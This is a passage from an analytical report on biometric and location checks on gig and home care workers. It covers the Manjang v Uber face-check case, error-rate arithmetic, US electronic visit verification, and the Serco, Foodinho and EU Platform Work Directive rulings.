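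Uber restored Manjang's account on 16 September 2021, after 139 days. Nobody wrote to tell him, although Uber says he went online about half an hour later. For privacy reasons, Uber's reviewers could no longer open the December selfie, so they could not confirm the failure and gave him the benefit of the doubt. In another case, being unable to open the photograph could leave a genuine worker unable to prove a mistake.

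#### The tribunal claim and the settlement

Manjang brought his claim on 1 October 2021. He alleged harassment related to race, victimisation (bad treatment because he had complained of discrimination) and indirect discrimination (a rule applied to everyone that puts one racial group at a disadvantage). Uber asked the tribunal to strike out the claim or, failing that, to make him pay a £1,000 deposit to continue. It argued that he had blamed biased software, but that the records showed the software had never failed him on a face check.

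Employment Judge Frazer refused to throw out Manjang's claim in July 2022. The records were "only one piece of the puzzle", and Uber had not yet produced any documents about the suspicious log-ins. The judge also let Manjang argue, as an alternative, that checks by human reviewers put Black and other non-white couriers at a disadvantage, and that Uber had subjected him to more checks than white colleagues. This seems fair, because he had based his claim on Uber's own explanation, and Uber was now asking the tribunal to throw the claim out on the ground that the explanation was false.

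Uber appealed, and the appeal judge paused the case so that Uber could first ask Judge Frazer to reconsider. In October 2023 Judge Frazer removed one allegation, about how Uber had conducted the litigation, but confirmed the refusal to strike out the claim. By then, the tribunal had set aside 17 days in November 2024 for a full hearing.

The two sides settled in March 2024, so the hearing never took place. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog* announced a financial settlement without giving the amount. The commission, which is Britain's equality regulator, and the union had both helped to pay for the case. The commission's chairwoman, Kishwer Falkner, objected that Uber had given Manjang no "clear and effective route to challenge the technology".

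The settlement did not establish whether the software was accurate, and BCLP's *UK HR Two Minute Monthly April 2024* (2024) notes that no tribunal will now test in this case whether it was racially biased. No one ruled on Farrar's allegation, published by the App Drivers & Couriers Union, that Uber had singled Manjang out for extra checks because of his ethnicity. The case is much better evidence about the appeals process, because Uber admitted that it had sent him wrong explanations and failed to pass on his complaint.

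The case also shows how hard it is to get such a question decided. After almost two and a half years, with two organisations funding it, it was still at a preliminary stage. Slides in the Discrimination Law Association's *AI and equality law* point out that a claimant may need costly technical experts, and that employment tribunals do not award costs to the winner. A courier without financial backing might well spend more on a claim than they had lost in earnings.

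### How small error rates add up

Even a very accurate check can eventually wrongly reject a worker who has to pass it repeatedly. If the false rejection rate for a single check is *p* and the results are independent, the chance of passing *n* checks in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one false rejection is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Number of checks | *p* = 0.1 per cent | *p* = 0.5 per cent |
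|---|---|---|
| 12 (one a month for a year) | 1 per cent | 6 per cent |
| 43 (Manjang's total in under eight months) | 4 per cent | 19 per cent |
| 200 | 18 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 250 (one every working day for a year) | 22 per cent | 71 per cent |

These rates are illustrative, not measurements of Uber's system. At such rates, a platform can truthfully advertise a check as 99.5 per cent accurate for genuine workers even though most of its regular workers fail it at some point.

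Rules that require a second failure help a good deal. At a false rejection rate of 0.5 per cent, the chance of two or more failures in 200 checks is about 26 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent it is under 2 per cent. A panel of reviewers can also help. If three reviewers each reject a genuine courier one time in ten, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two reject the same genuine courier is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 per cent.

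But the errors are unlikely to be independent. All three reviewers see the same dark selfie, and if one of them misjudges it, the others probably will too. Uber's two wrong decisions about the bearded driver are an example, because the second set of reviewers saw the same difference between the pictures as the first.

A worker's own results are similarly linked, because an old profile picture, a poor camera or a face that the software handles badly will affect every check. If 1,000 genuine workers each go through 200 checks, with an average false rejection rate of 0.5 per cent, the 200,000 checks will produce about 1,000 false rejections. If every worker faces the same risk, about 633 will fail at least once and 264 will fail twice or more. If instead 50 workers fail one check in ten and the other 950 never fail, the average rate is the same, but those 50 will fail about 20 times each, and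 almost all of them will lose their accounts under a two-failure rule.

When errors cluster, the simple formula therefore overstates how many people will fail and badly understates the risk for those prone to errors. A platform that looks only at its average error rate can't tell whether errors are clustered. It needs to count failures per worker and check whether those who fail most have something in common.

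#### Differences between groups

Critics of Uber's checks often cite two American studies that did not measure how often the software wrongly rejects drivers. The union points to 2018 research at MIT that found error rates of up to 20 per cent in Microsoft's software, with the worst results for dark-skinned women. The software in that test guessed whether a face was male or female, which is a different task from checking whether two photographs show the same person.

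According to Carey, a 2019 NIST study found that algorithms misidentified people of colour up to 100 times more often than white people. The study's very large gaps were in false matches, which let impostors pass the check but don't lock out genuine drivers.

NIST found much smaller differences in false rejections, often less than threefold, and these varied between algorithms. In lower-quality photographs from border crossings, however, false rejections were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. A courier's selfie on a dark street is probably closer in quality to those photographs than to a passport photograph. NIST's current demographics leaderboard lists results for each algorithm separately, so a platform should look up the one it uses instead of relying on an average or a rival's score. It would also need to test the software on its own workers' selfies.

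Even a threefold difference in false rejection rates matters when checks are frequent. Over 200 checks, a worker in a group with a rate of 0.1 per cent has an 18 per cent chance of being wrongly rejected at least once, compared with 45 per cent for a worker in a group with a rate of 0.3 per cent.

Choosing human reviewers may not avoid the problem, as Manjang's lawyers argued, because people can find it harder to recognise faces of another race. Passengers also make many mistakes. An Uber manager told the magistrates that 97 to 98 per cent of complaints about the wrong driver were unfounded. Because impostors are rare, false alarms from either people or software can easily outnumber real ones.

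### The checks on food couriers since 2025

Ministers have pressed food delivery platforms to expand face checks to stop people working illegally. Couriers are usually self-employed and may send a substitute. The Caterer's *Deliveroo, Uber Eats and Just Eat to crack down on illegal workers* reports the government's view that a "small minority" had used this arrangement to avoid right-to-work checks. The Sun found people renting accounts through social media, according to Biometric Update's *UK delivery apps increase face verification checks as widespread account sharing alleged*. Some of the renters were migrants, and asylum seekers generally can't work during their first year in the country.

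Deliveroo, Just Eat and Uber Eats met ministers on 30 June 2025 and agreed to strengthen their checks within 90 days, according to the Home Office's *Delivery firms to bolster rider security checks to stop illegal working*. Just Eat would move from monthly to daily face checks, while Deliveroo and Uber Eats would make their existing checks more frequent and more sophisticated. The companies were already voluntarily checking that account holders and registered substitutes had the right to work.

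In July the Home Office also agreed to give the companies the locations of hotels that house asylum seekers. Personnel Today reports that this was meant to help the companies spot patterns of misuse and suspend accounts quickly. It may well help, but an innocent courier who lives near such a hotel or often delivers there could look suspicious.

A right-to-work check establishes whether a named person may legally work, usually when that person joins, while a face check tests whether the same person is holding the phone today. The Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025 provides for extending compulsory right-to-work checks to companies that use gig workers, and Catering Today reports that ministers launched a consultation on the plans. According to the Home Office, a company must check that everybody who works on its behalf has the legal right to do so. The daily selfie came from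 the voluntary agreement, not from this duty. As with Uber's London licence, the government seeks a result and the platforms choose face verification to achieve it, but the selfie is still compulsory for the courier.

The Home Office says in *New operational partnership with delivery giants to combat illegal working* that identity and right-to-work checks have led the platforms to remove "thousands" of people. Account sharing is clearly a bigger problem in food delivery than among Uber's London drivers, where the company found 24 impostors, so the case for checking couriers is stronger in that respect. But the Home Office's figure doesn't separate people who failed a face check from those who had no right to work, or show how many later won their accounts back. Genuine couriers whom the software wrongly rejected could therefore be counted as successes.

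The platforms have publicly supported the policy. Deliveroo said it took a "zero tolerance approach" to abuse. Workplace Journal's *Government partners with food delivery companies in illegal working crackdown* reports that Just Eat said it was working with the Home Office to close loopholes. The App Drivers & Couriers Union had already argued in 2021 that mandatory face checks were intrusive, inaccurate and out of proportion to the fraud. Its argument about proportion is weaker for couriers, given the trade in rented accounts, but its complaints about wrongful deactivation matter more because each courier now faces many more checks. Italy's data protection authority, by contrast, has ordered a platform to stop using face checks on its riders.

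At a false rejection rate of 0.5 per cent, Just Eat's move from monthly to daily checks would raise a full-time courier's chance of at least one false rejection in a year from 6 to 71 per cent. Daily checks will make renting out an account less convenient but not impossible, because an account holder could take the selfie in the morning and then hand the phone to somebody else, much as a care worker can clock in outside a client's house and drive away. Several checks a day at random times would be harder to evade, but they would also give honest couriers more chances to fail, and some would come in the middle of a delivery.

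A courier on a bicycle has no private hire licence for TfL to revoke, so a wrong result does not also bar the courier from driving a minicab. But that leaves no licensing decision for a magistrates' court to overturn. If an appeal to the platform fails, the courier may have to bring the kind of claim that took Manjang almost two and a half years to settle.

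## Opt-outs and consultation: home care programmes and the Serco Leisure order

An appeal or a tribunal claim helps a worker only after they have lost work because of a check. Letting workers choose how to prove the same fact, or consulting them before the system starts, could prevent that loss. Home care workers in the United States have had some choice and some consultation, but the alternatives often had drawbacks, and federal officials overruled part of what California had worked out with its care workers and clients. In Britain, the data protection regulator ordered Serco Leisure to stop scanning workers' faces, partly because staff had no clear way to refuse.

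### Ways to avoid GPS

The people Miller and colleagues interviewed used a state-issued device, an app, a landline or a web page for electronic visit verification (EVV). The method depended on state rules, agency policy and sometimes the choice of the worker or client. Many switched between methods, for instance using the landline at home and a mobile phone when out.

Calling in from the client's landline is the simplest way to avoid GPS, and one Ohio worker said tracking wasn't an issue for her because she did this. When the call goes through the first time, it is close to a meaningful opt-out, because it proves the same facts and the worker gets the same pay. But the client has to have a landline, and this doesn't work for a shift that starts at the client's workplace. If the line is busy and the system records a late start, the worker loses wages for avoiding GPS.

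Web entry avoided GPS, the voice check and the phone call. It suited one autistic client, who limits herself to three phone calls a day because of sensory overload. She thought her care was better because of the type of EVV she used. For other clients, web entry meant typing their Social Security number, which identity thieves can exploit. One said the website wasn't encrypted. Another was still in court over a former worker who had stolen her identity. She said she needed only her Medicaid number to receive care, and that nothing in federal law required her Social Security number for EVV.

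Web entry was also so slow that one worker quit over it, and that alone makes it fail the test of a meaningful opt-out. The test considers only how an alternative burdens the worker, so it misses the risk that the Social Security number created for the client. Web entry could also affect a worker's standing if the state treats it as a manual edit, because agencies with many manual edits now attract scrutiny.

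Some people never weighed these costs because they didn't know enough to opt out of tracking or choose an alternative. Most states allowed web entry all the time, not just as a backup, but many did not openly say so. Several interviewees didn't know whether their system used GPS.

### The exemption for live-in carers

Under federal guidance from 2019, EVV does not apply to care workers who live with the client, because their care isn't considered an "in-home visit". States may still require it, particularly where Medicaid pays by the hour, according to *CMS Guidance Addresses Significant EVV Questions*, a summary by NASDDDS, an association of state disability directors. Disability Scoop's *Feds Weigh In On Medicaid Caregiver Check-In Mandate* reports that advocates thought the guidance did not go far enough.

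The exemption makes sense because a location reading is almost useless here. A mother who looks after her disabled son would be at home anyway, and the reading can't show whether she is bathing him or asleep.

States have handled the exemption in different ways:

- Maryland's agency for developmental disabilities requires a yearly request and proof of residence, as Maryland DDA's *Electronic Visit Verification Exemption for Live-in Caregivers Guidance* (2023) sets out.
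- Florida has exempted some live-in care in one of its programmes for disabled people, according to Florida APD's *Clarification on Electronic Visit Verification (EVV) Live-In Caregiver Exemption* (2021).
- North Carolina refuses the exemption if a client has several workers and only one lives in, according to NC Medicaid's *Electronic Visit Verification and In-Home Caregivers* (2020). This could discourage a family from hiring someone to give the live-in carer a rest.
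- Ohio's Medicaid department has to approve each exemption, as Sandata's *View Approved Live-In Caregiver Exemptions* explains. In 2026 the department proposed extending EVV to live-in carers.

California also exempts live-in carers, but a worker who spends a couple of nights a week at the client's house does not count as one. The exemption would not help Rafaela either, because although she sometimes brings her mother to her own house, they live at separate addresses. Objecting to the check does not qualify anyone for the exemption, which depends on where people live.

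Colorado is now withdrawing its live-in exemption, though the state's Medicaid department revised the exemption process only in January 2025. HCPF (2025) listed three grounds for exemption: living with the client, extenuating circumstances, and a reasonable modification under the Americans with Disabilities Act. Carers could prove a shared address with documents such as tax returns, vehicle registrations or insurance policies, so some of them disclosed personal records to avoid the intrusion of visit checks.

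The department proposed ending the live-in exemption. *'Medicaid's always got a bullseye on its back'* (Wood, 2026) reported in early November that carers had warned that families might have to choose between pay and urgent care as a result. A parent whose child has a seizure at 3am won't stop to open an app. She could enter the time afterwards, but Colorado already expects clients who direct their own care to reach an EVV score of 80 per cent, and late entries might count against them.

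The department went ahead. Wood (2026) reports in *Parent caregivers worry about an uncertain future* that it expects to save more than $50 million from the state's general fund. But this figure also includes cuts to home care services, so it is a poor guide to what EVV for live-in carers would save. On 3 December, Ramsey (2026) reported in *New requirements coming for Colorado live-in caregivers* that a mother in southern Colorado was worried about the effect on her family.

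### What the stakeholder clause requires

The 21st Century Cures Act requires each state, when it introduces EVV, to take into account a stakeholder process that includes input from clients, family carers, the people who provide the care, and other stakeholders the state identifies in line with federal guidance.

This is a fairly weak duty. A state has to hear from these groups and consider what they say, but it doesn't have to reach agreement with them, adopt any of their proposals or explain why it rejected them. The clause sets no minimum number of meetings and no deadline for holding them. A state could choose its software first, hold a single webinar when workers and clients could change very little, and still argue that it had complied.

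The Act separately requires states to consult care agencies to keep the system minimally burdensome. The clause on workers and clients has no such stated purpose, so it is harder for them to argue that a state fell short.

California set a higher standard. Its law, as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code*, requires officials to work with stakeholders to find the "least intrusive manner" of recording where care takes place. It also bans officials from using EVV information to reduce a client's hours and from creating a system of violations for workers as part of EVV. A ban on cutting hours would have reassured the client elsewhere who counted minutes in her head because she feared losing future services to EVV errors. However, the law also requires officials to avoid federal penalties, and it limits the search for the least intrusive method to what federal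 law allows.

### California: a promise of no GPS

In-Home Supportive Services (IHSS) is California's main home care programme. Together with a smaller related programme, it covers more than a million clients and workers, and clients direct their own care. According to Miller and colleagues, two of the workers' unions, SEIU Local 2015 and United Domestic Workers, objected to any system that required data in real time, which they called "inherently burdensome". SEIU Local 2015 says in *Upcoming changes to California's Electronic Visit Verification (EVV) program* that it joined disability groups in pressing for the least invasive system possible. Disability Rights California's *DRC Position on Electronic Visit Verification (EVV)* also called for disabled people and their families to help decide policy.

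California held four statewide meetings, which drew 200 to 250 people, according to the California Department of Social Services page *Electronic Visit Verification (EVV) Stakeholder*. The department planned to show people a prototype of its web portal in November 2018, revise it, and show it again the following spring. It promised that EVV would not require GPS or change how or where clients received care, and would build on the electronic timesheets many workers already used. The published principles don't mention biometrics, and workers sign in to the app with a username and password.

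Under this first system, the worker entered her start time, end time and location on an electronic timesheet. She could do so later, and for the location she only had to choose "home", "community" or both. Since January 2021, workers who certify that they live with their client have had to report only the hours they worked.

#### The federal objection

CMS, the federal Medicaid agency, decided that the timesheets weren't enough and wanted the system itself to record the location electronically at the start and end of care. Disability Rights California says that CMS first indicated the timesheets would be acceptable, but had changed its mind by December 2020. The state had some warning, though, because the 2019 federal guidance said that web-based timesheets alone were not sufficient, according to a bulletin announcing it. Perhaps officials were more encouraging in private than in writing.

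California paid penalties from January 2021. In July 2023 the state accepted location and real-time reporting, but it kept much of the rest of its existing system.

| Feature | First system | Since July 2023, for workers who live elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| When the worker reports | Later, on the timesheet | At the start and end of each workday |
| Location | The worker states it | The system captures it if she chooses "home" |
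| Basis for pay | Hours the worker reports and the client approves | The same |
| Mistakes | The worker corrects them before submitting | The same |

CDSS's *In-Home Supportive Services (IHSS) Electronic Visit Verification (EVV) Location Services* (2023), a set of questions and answers for workers, frankly addresses why the state is introducing location services after telling people there would be no GPS tracking. It cites the federal decision and the penalties as the reasons.

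SEIU Local 2015 distinguishes between "geo-location", a snapshot taken when the worker checks in or out, and GPS, which it describes as live tracking. The distinction matters because a snapshot doesn't track a client around town. But the names are misleading, since a phone can also use GPS to take a snapshot. The union also points out that the state already has the client's address, so the reading doesn't reveal a new one, though it does show when the worker was there.

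#### What workers kept

A worker can check in through the app, the web portal or the client's landline. If she starts her day at the grocery store, she chooses "community" and the system doesn't capture her location. This protects clients' outings better than a rule that every shift must begin at home, but it isn't a general opt-out. Only shopping, errands, trips to medical appointments and sometimes laundry count as community services, so a worker who chose "community" when starting work in the client's home would be making a false record. CDSS also warns that choosing it repeatedly may prompt the state to follow up.

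A worker who forgets to check in can enter the times later without going back to the client's home, and SEIU Local 2015 says the system does not capture her location when she does. The union also says state law protects her from any penalty for the error. A worker who forgot every day would therefore never supply a location, although it's unclear how long the state would allow this.

California's most valuable protection is probably its pay rule. CDSS's *Electronic Visit Verification (EVV) for Recipients and Providers* confirms that the state pays a worker for the hours she reports, not the time between check-in and check-out. A busy phone line or a slow app therefore doesn't automatically reduce her wages, though it can in Illinois or in English councils that pay by the recorded minute. The recorded times also appear on her timesheet, usually within minutes if she uses the app, so she can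 correct mistakes before she submits her hours.

This weakens the check as a defence against fraud. A worker and client who collude can still report hours of care that never happened, as long as somebody checks in and out. But collusion defeats most versions of EVV anyway, and a state can question a claim of five hours for a three-hour visit.

Even under the rules as written, a worker whose shift crosses midnight has to check out and immediately check back in, although the union said the state was trying to automate this. The state and the union describe how the rules should work. Only a survey of workers or the payroll records could establish how often check-ins fail in practice.

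Consultation made a difference in California. Workers and clients saw the system before they had to use it, and they kept most of their gains on pay, errors and live-in care after the federal objection. But CMS had the final say on location, and the stakeholder clause did not require it to accept what Californians had agreed among themselves.

### Banning GPS instead of opting out

A federal ban would have prevented that outcome. Miller and colleagues recommended that Congress prohibit GPS tracking in EVV and the use of Social Security numbers as identification. They also wanted CMS to require a grace period for logging in and out, and to let workers stay logged in when they go out with a client.

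The draft successor to the Cures Act included a ban on geolocation and biometrics, but state Medicaid directors opposed it and it never became law.

A ban protects people who would never dare to refuse. To use an opt-out, a person has to find out about the alternative, ask for it and risk annoying an employer. That is a lot to expect of a worker earning $13 an hour, and it may be even harder for a client who relies on her worker to get out of bed.

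But a ban on geolocation alone could have caused new problems. CMS requires systems to capture location electronically and won't accept a worker's own statement of where she is. Without GPS, states would have had to rely mostly on landlines and devices fixed in the home, which are awkward for clients who go out a lot or have no landline. Some workers also like clocking in by phone. Congress would have needed to relax the location requirement as well, for instance by accepting workers' own statements, as California's first system did.

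### The Serco Leisure order

In February 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, ordered Serco Leisure to stop scanning its employees' faces and fingerprints to record their attendance. Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres on behalf of local trusts, used face recognition at 38 sites and also scanned fingerprints at two of them, according to ICO (2024). The regulator issued nine notices, to Serco Leisure, Serco Jersey and seven trusts, which had three months to stop the scanning and destroy any biometric data that the law didn't require them to keep.

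The scans covered 2,283 people, according to a commentary by the law firm DLA Piper. Serco had introduced them because staff made mistakes on paper sign-in sheets and a minority abused the sheets. Employees had also misused ID cards. Worrying about abuse is reasonable, since it's easy to sign in for a colleague who is running late, or to swipe their card.

The ICO concluded that Serco had not shown why it needed biometrics when ID cards or fobs were available. According to DLA Piper, Serco had too little evidence that eliminating abuse was necessary and not just a further benefit to the company. Serco also had not shown that it had considered alternatives such as disciplining the people responsible. The sites averaged about 60 employees each, not all of whom would have been on shift at once, so a duty manager could probably have noticed an absence without face scans.

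#### Why staff had no real choice

Serco had other ways to record attendance, but it didn't tell employees about them, even when one employee complained. The ICO found that Serco had presented the scans as a requirement for getting paid. The same problem arose in the states that allowed web entry for EVV but didn't say so, except that Serco's staff also had reason to think they would lose their wages if they refused.

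Serco told National Technology News (*ICO orders leisure firm to stop using facial recognition to monitor staff*) that the technology made clocking in "easier and simpler", that the company had engaged with staff beforehand and that they had received the technology well. Serco had also taken outside legal advice that the scans were allowed, and it complained that the ICO had known about them for some years.

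Many employees may well have liked the system because a face scan is quicker than finding a fob, but that doesn't mean each of them agreed freely, particularly if nobody had told them about the alternative. Telling staff about a new system and asking what they think is consultation only if their answers can change it. Serco hasn't said whether staff's answers changed anything.

Staff had been handing over their biometric data for years before the regulator stopped it. DLA Piper dates the start of the scans to May 2017, while Serco's statement implies about 2019.

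### Consent between unequal parties

UK data protection law requires an employer to have a lawful basis for using personal data and to meet a separate condition for sensitive data such as face scans that identify people. Consent can satisfy both requirements, but Serco did not rely on it. According to DLA Piper, Serco relied on three other grounds, and the ICO rejected all of them.

| Serco's ground | Its argument | Why it failed |
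|---|---|---|
| Employment contract | It had to record attendance to carry out the contract | Recording attendance doesn't ordinarily require biometrics |
| Legitimate interests | It needed to prevent abuse of the old systems | It gave too little weight to the intrusion, and staff had no clear way to object |
| Employment law | It had to comply with rules on working time, wages and tax | It had not identified a specific legal duty that required biometrics |

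Because of the imbalance of power, employees might not have felt able to object, even if Serco had told them they could. This was one reason why the company's interests did not outweigh theirs. The order is therefore not a ruling that workers can never consent.

The law firm DLA Piper thinks an employer could ask for consent instead, but only if employees can genuinely refuse, which means that another way of recording attendance must always be available in practice. *Processing biometric data*, advice from the law firm Bevan Brittan, adds that employees must feel able to object even when they have an alternative, so offering a fob isn't enough if managers make staff uncomfortable about asking for it.

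An employer can't easily argue both that face scans are necessary and that workers consent to them. If a fob works well enough for everyone who objects, it is hard to argue that the scans are necessary. But an employer that insists only a face scan will do can't offer a real alternative, so it can't rely on consent.

The ICO published guidance on biometric data on the day of the order, and had issued guidance on monitoring workers the year before. Serco does not appear to have appealed. The order leaves some room for biometric attendance checks, but DLA Piper expects them to be the exception. It says an employer would need evidence that abuse is widespread and that less intrusive methods have failed.

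Delivery platforms have a better case than Serco on that point. No manager sees a courier start work, a fob would be as easy to lend as a phone, and people openly rent out accounts. But a platform would still have to show that daily selfies were proportionate and that couriers knew how to object. Uber's option of human checking would not be enough, because the courier still has to take the photograph.

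For EVV, federal law does require a record of each visit, but it doesn't require biometrics, so a US state that adds a face or voice check can no more cite a legal duty to do so than Serco could. Californian law and the ICO apply similar tests of whether a less intrusive method would do. California's officials thought one would but, unlike the ICO, had no power to enforce that view.

### Workers who collect their own data

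Workers can also try to benefit from monitoring by keeping their own records. Earlier projects include Turkopticon, which lets online pieceworkers rate the people who hire them, and the Shipt Calculator, which helped delivery workers compare their earnings. *Exploring Data-Driven Advocacy in Home Healthcare Work* describes a similar attempt with home care workers in New York State.

The researchers adapted WeClock, an open-source phone app that runs in the background and tracks location, movement and the use of work apps. It also prompts workers to write about their day. Unlike EVV data, the data stay on the worker's phone unless she decides to share them. Six workers tried the app for a week, and 13 took part in a longer trial. The researchers also held discussions with worker advocates before and after the trials.

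Individual workers found it useful to reflect on their working conditions. The advocates were more interested in combining many workers' data to support campaigns, because one person's records won't persuade a legislator. Workers who put in the effort wanted some benefit soon, but a campaign for higher pay can take years. The workers were also more willing than the advocates expected to share data with their employers, but more cautious about their clients' data.

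The results were less powerful than people had hoped. The data mostly confirmed what advocates already knew, and advocacy groups had limited resources to use them. The researchers suggest combining the data with workers' own stories, and having advocates manage the data so that workers have less to do.

The study was small, and its main partner, an organisation affiliated with a healthcare union, recruited most of the workers. All the participants were Black or African American women with Android phones and US citizenship, so the trial left out the many immigrants who do this work. It also tested a separate app rather than workers' use of their EVV records, so it can't show whether a worker with her own log would win a pay dispute.

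A second tracker is an odd remedy for workers who already object to the first. It gives a worker evidence, but Medicaid payment still depends on the agency's EVV record, and she has to do extra work to challenge that record. Letting her see and correct it, as California does, would give her much of the same protection without another app. But the official record wouldn't capture unpaid travel or stress, which are among the things advocates most need to prove.

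## Rules on identity checks and deactivation in Italy, the European Union and Australia

Italy, the European Union and Australia have tried three ways of protecting platform workers from wrongful lockouts. Italy's data protection authority ordered a delivery company to stop its face checks. An EU directive allows the checks but requires a person to make any decision to suspend a worker. Australia lets deactivated workers challenge the decision before a tribunal. Stopping the checks prevents false rejections but also removes whatever protection the checks gave. Under the other two approaches, a driver wrongly rejected by the software can still be without work for weeks.

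### Italy: the order against Foodinho

Foodinho runs the Glovo delivery platform in Italy. The country's data protection authority, the Garante, began investigating it after press reports about Sebastian Galassi, a rider who died in a road accident in Florence in October 2022 while making a delivery. According to the full decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), an employee disabled Galassi's account so that nobody else could use it, choosing "other" from a list of reasons that didn't include death. The system then automatically sent Galassi a message about his deactivation.

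The inspectors found that Foodinho deactivated 6,369 rider accounts in 2022 and imposed 53,861 blocks, nearly 150 a day. It had 36,545 active riders that year, meaning those who had made at least one delivery since January. The system blocked a rider automatically if, for example, a document had expired or the rider needed to hand over customers' cash. A member of staff had to check the rider's documents before lifting the block. Many of these blocks were probably justified, so the total is not a count of errors.

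Deactivation took two emails. The first accused the rider of possible fraud or another breach and allowed six days for a reply. It also suspended the account, so riders lost work before they could explain themselves. If the rider didn't reply, or staff rejected the explanation, a second email closed the account.

Foodinho maintained that people made these decisions, and submitted an expert report as evidence. The expert argued that the workload was light enough for staff to handle by hand. But the Garante calculated that there were nearly 40 per cent more deactivations a day than the expert had assumed, even excluding blocks. A more basic flaw was that the expert had searched only for records linked to an operator's email address, so the search could not find accounts that the system had closed by itself.

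The Garante concluded that software alone had made the decisions to block accounts and some decisions to disconnect riders. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to have a person review such a decision, to give their views and to contest it. Foodinho had not set up adequate safeguards for these rights. Staff at outside call centres had also deactivated riders, and Foodinho had no evidence that it had told them how to do so.

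### Why the Garante stopped the face checks

Foodinho began using face checks in November 2020. Software from the US company Jumio compared a rider's selfie with the photograph on an identity document, and riders then had to take new selfies at random times. A rider who refused or failed a check could still work shifts already booked but couldn't book more, and could eventually lose the account.

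In July 2022 the company suspended the checks because of bugs. The app sometimes closed by itself during a check, and the system recorded this as a failed attempt, which could lead to an unjustified block. A rider could therefore fail a check without the software comparing any faces. The error rates that NIST publishes for face verification algorithms don't include such failures, so a platform measuring how often it rejects genuine workers has to count crashes as well.

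Foodinho restarted the checks in February 2023 with about 3 per cent of its active riders, expanded them to a third of riders by mid-March, and later extended them nationwide. During the trial, riders had to take one selfie a day. The company said the checks deterred *caporalato*, the exploitation of workers by illegal middlemen, but accepted that they couldn't prevent it alone.

The Garante objected mainly that no Italian law authorised the checks. Under the GDPR, an employer or platform generally needs a specific basis in law, with safeguards for the people concerned, to use biometric data to manage work. Foodinho cited a collective agreement, an anti-exploitation agreement with the local authorities and its duty to prevent crime within the company, but none of these mentioned biometric data.

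The Garante's reasoning goes further than the Serco Leisure order, which rested partly on the availability of fobs and ID cards, because it would apply even if a platform had no other way to check who was working. The Garante's order binds only Foodinho, but any platform that uses face checks in Italy for the same purpose has the same legal problem.

Two of the Garante's other arguments are weaker. It inferred from the seven-month suspension that the checks were not indispensable, but a company can keep delivering food without a check that reduces fraud. It also pointed out that a rider could pass the check and then hand over the phone, but a check that stops some account sharing may still be worth having. The lack of a legal basis was enough to decide the matter without these arguments.

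The Garante fined Foodinho €5 million, banned it from processing riders' biometric data and ordered it to delete what it held, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Privacy Supervisor sanctions Foodinho for personal data breaches*. Foodinho also had to give riders a way to get a person involved in automated decisions. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) adds that the company had to prevent discriminatory uses of customer feedback.

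Foodinho had gone to court over an earlier fine of €2.6 million, but this time it said it would accept the orders and pay a reduced penalty. The Garante gave it 120 days instead of 30 to delete the biometric data. The full fine was about €137 per active rider, but riders receive none of it. A rider who lost shifts because of a bug would have to claim damages separately.

### Which identity checks the EU directive allows

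The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers companies that use automated systems to organise people's work through an app or website. It applies to drivers and couriers, and to carers who find clients through such a platform. A conventional home care agency that only asks its staff to clock in electronically probably falls outside it.

Article 7 of the directive bans one-to-many identification, in which software compares a worker's face with the stored faces of many people to find out who the worker is. Platforms may still use one-to-one verification, which compares a new photograph only with data the same person supplied earlier, if the GDPR and national law allow it.

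The distinction affects accuracy as well as privacy. The chance of an error grows with each face searched, as it does with repeated checks on one worker. NIST's guidelines allow a false match rate of one in 10,000. At that rate, if errors are independent, a search of the faces of Foodinho's 36,545 active riders would have a 97 per cent chance of producing at least one false match, while a comparison with one stored face would have a 0.01 per cent chance. A platform could reduce false matches by requiring a much closer match, but it would then miss more of the people it was looking for.

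The ban rules out searching every stored face, which is a good way to find a person who has opened several accounts under different names. One-to-one checks can't detect this if each account has a genuine photograph of that person.

The directive's introduction notes that people rent accounts to undocumented migrants and minors, and calls reliable identity verification "key". But the directive gives platforms no new right to carry out face checks, and it leaves the legality of one-to-one checks to other laws. The Garante's objection therefore still stands unless Italian law now expressly authorises such checks.

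Article 7 also stops platforms from collecting data about people when they are not working or offering to work. Foodinho's app had recorded riders' locations even when they hadn't opened it. Platforms also may not process personal data to infer someone's migration status. An EU platform that used the locations of asylum hotels to look for shared accounts, as British platforms can, might well break that rule.

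#### Consent

According to the directive's introduction, platforms should not rely on workers' consent at all to process personal data, because workers often can't refuse without harming their relationship with the platform. The Serco Leisure order, by contrast, left open the possibility that employees could consent if they had a real alternative.

This advice appears in recital 39 but not in any of the articles on automated management. Recitals help courts interpret a directive but don't create duties by themselves. A worker challenging a consent form would still have to rely on the GDPR's requirement that consent be freely given, and ask the court to interpret that requirement in light of the recital.

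### Who decides, who explains and who has a say

Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Restriction includes any limit on access to the account or to jobs, so Foodinho's practice of stopping riders from booking new shifts would probably count as one.

A person who just clicks "confirm" would satisfy the wording of that rule. The directive partly guards against this by requiring that staff who oversee automated systems have the training and authority to overrule them, and that these staff be protected from dismissal for doing so. But Foodinho's expert report shows how hard it can be for an outsider to tell whether anybody made a real decision.

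The worker must receive written reasons no later than the day a suspension takes effect, and must be able to discuss them with a contact person who has the competence and authority the role requires. In the Manjang case, the support staff couldn't see the face-check records. Contact persons with so little information would probably not satisfy this rule.

If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to give a reasoned reply in writing. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making the decision, or pay adequate compensation if correction is impossible. The deadline for correction can therefore pass before the reply is due. A worker who asks for a review ten days after a suspension might get a reply on day 24, ten days after the platform should have corrected its mistake.

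Self-employed people who legally count as "business users" of a platform don't get the Article 11 rights to an explanation and review. An older EU regulation covers them instead. It requires platforms to handle complaints within a reasonable time but sets no two-week limit. A person must still make any decision to suspend them.

The duties to inform and consult start before a worker has any complaint:

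- A platform must tell workers by their first working day what its automated systems monitor and what can lead to suspension.
- It must ask for workers' views when it assesses the risks of processing their data, and give the assessment to their representatives.
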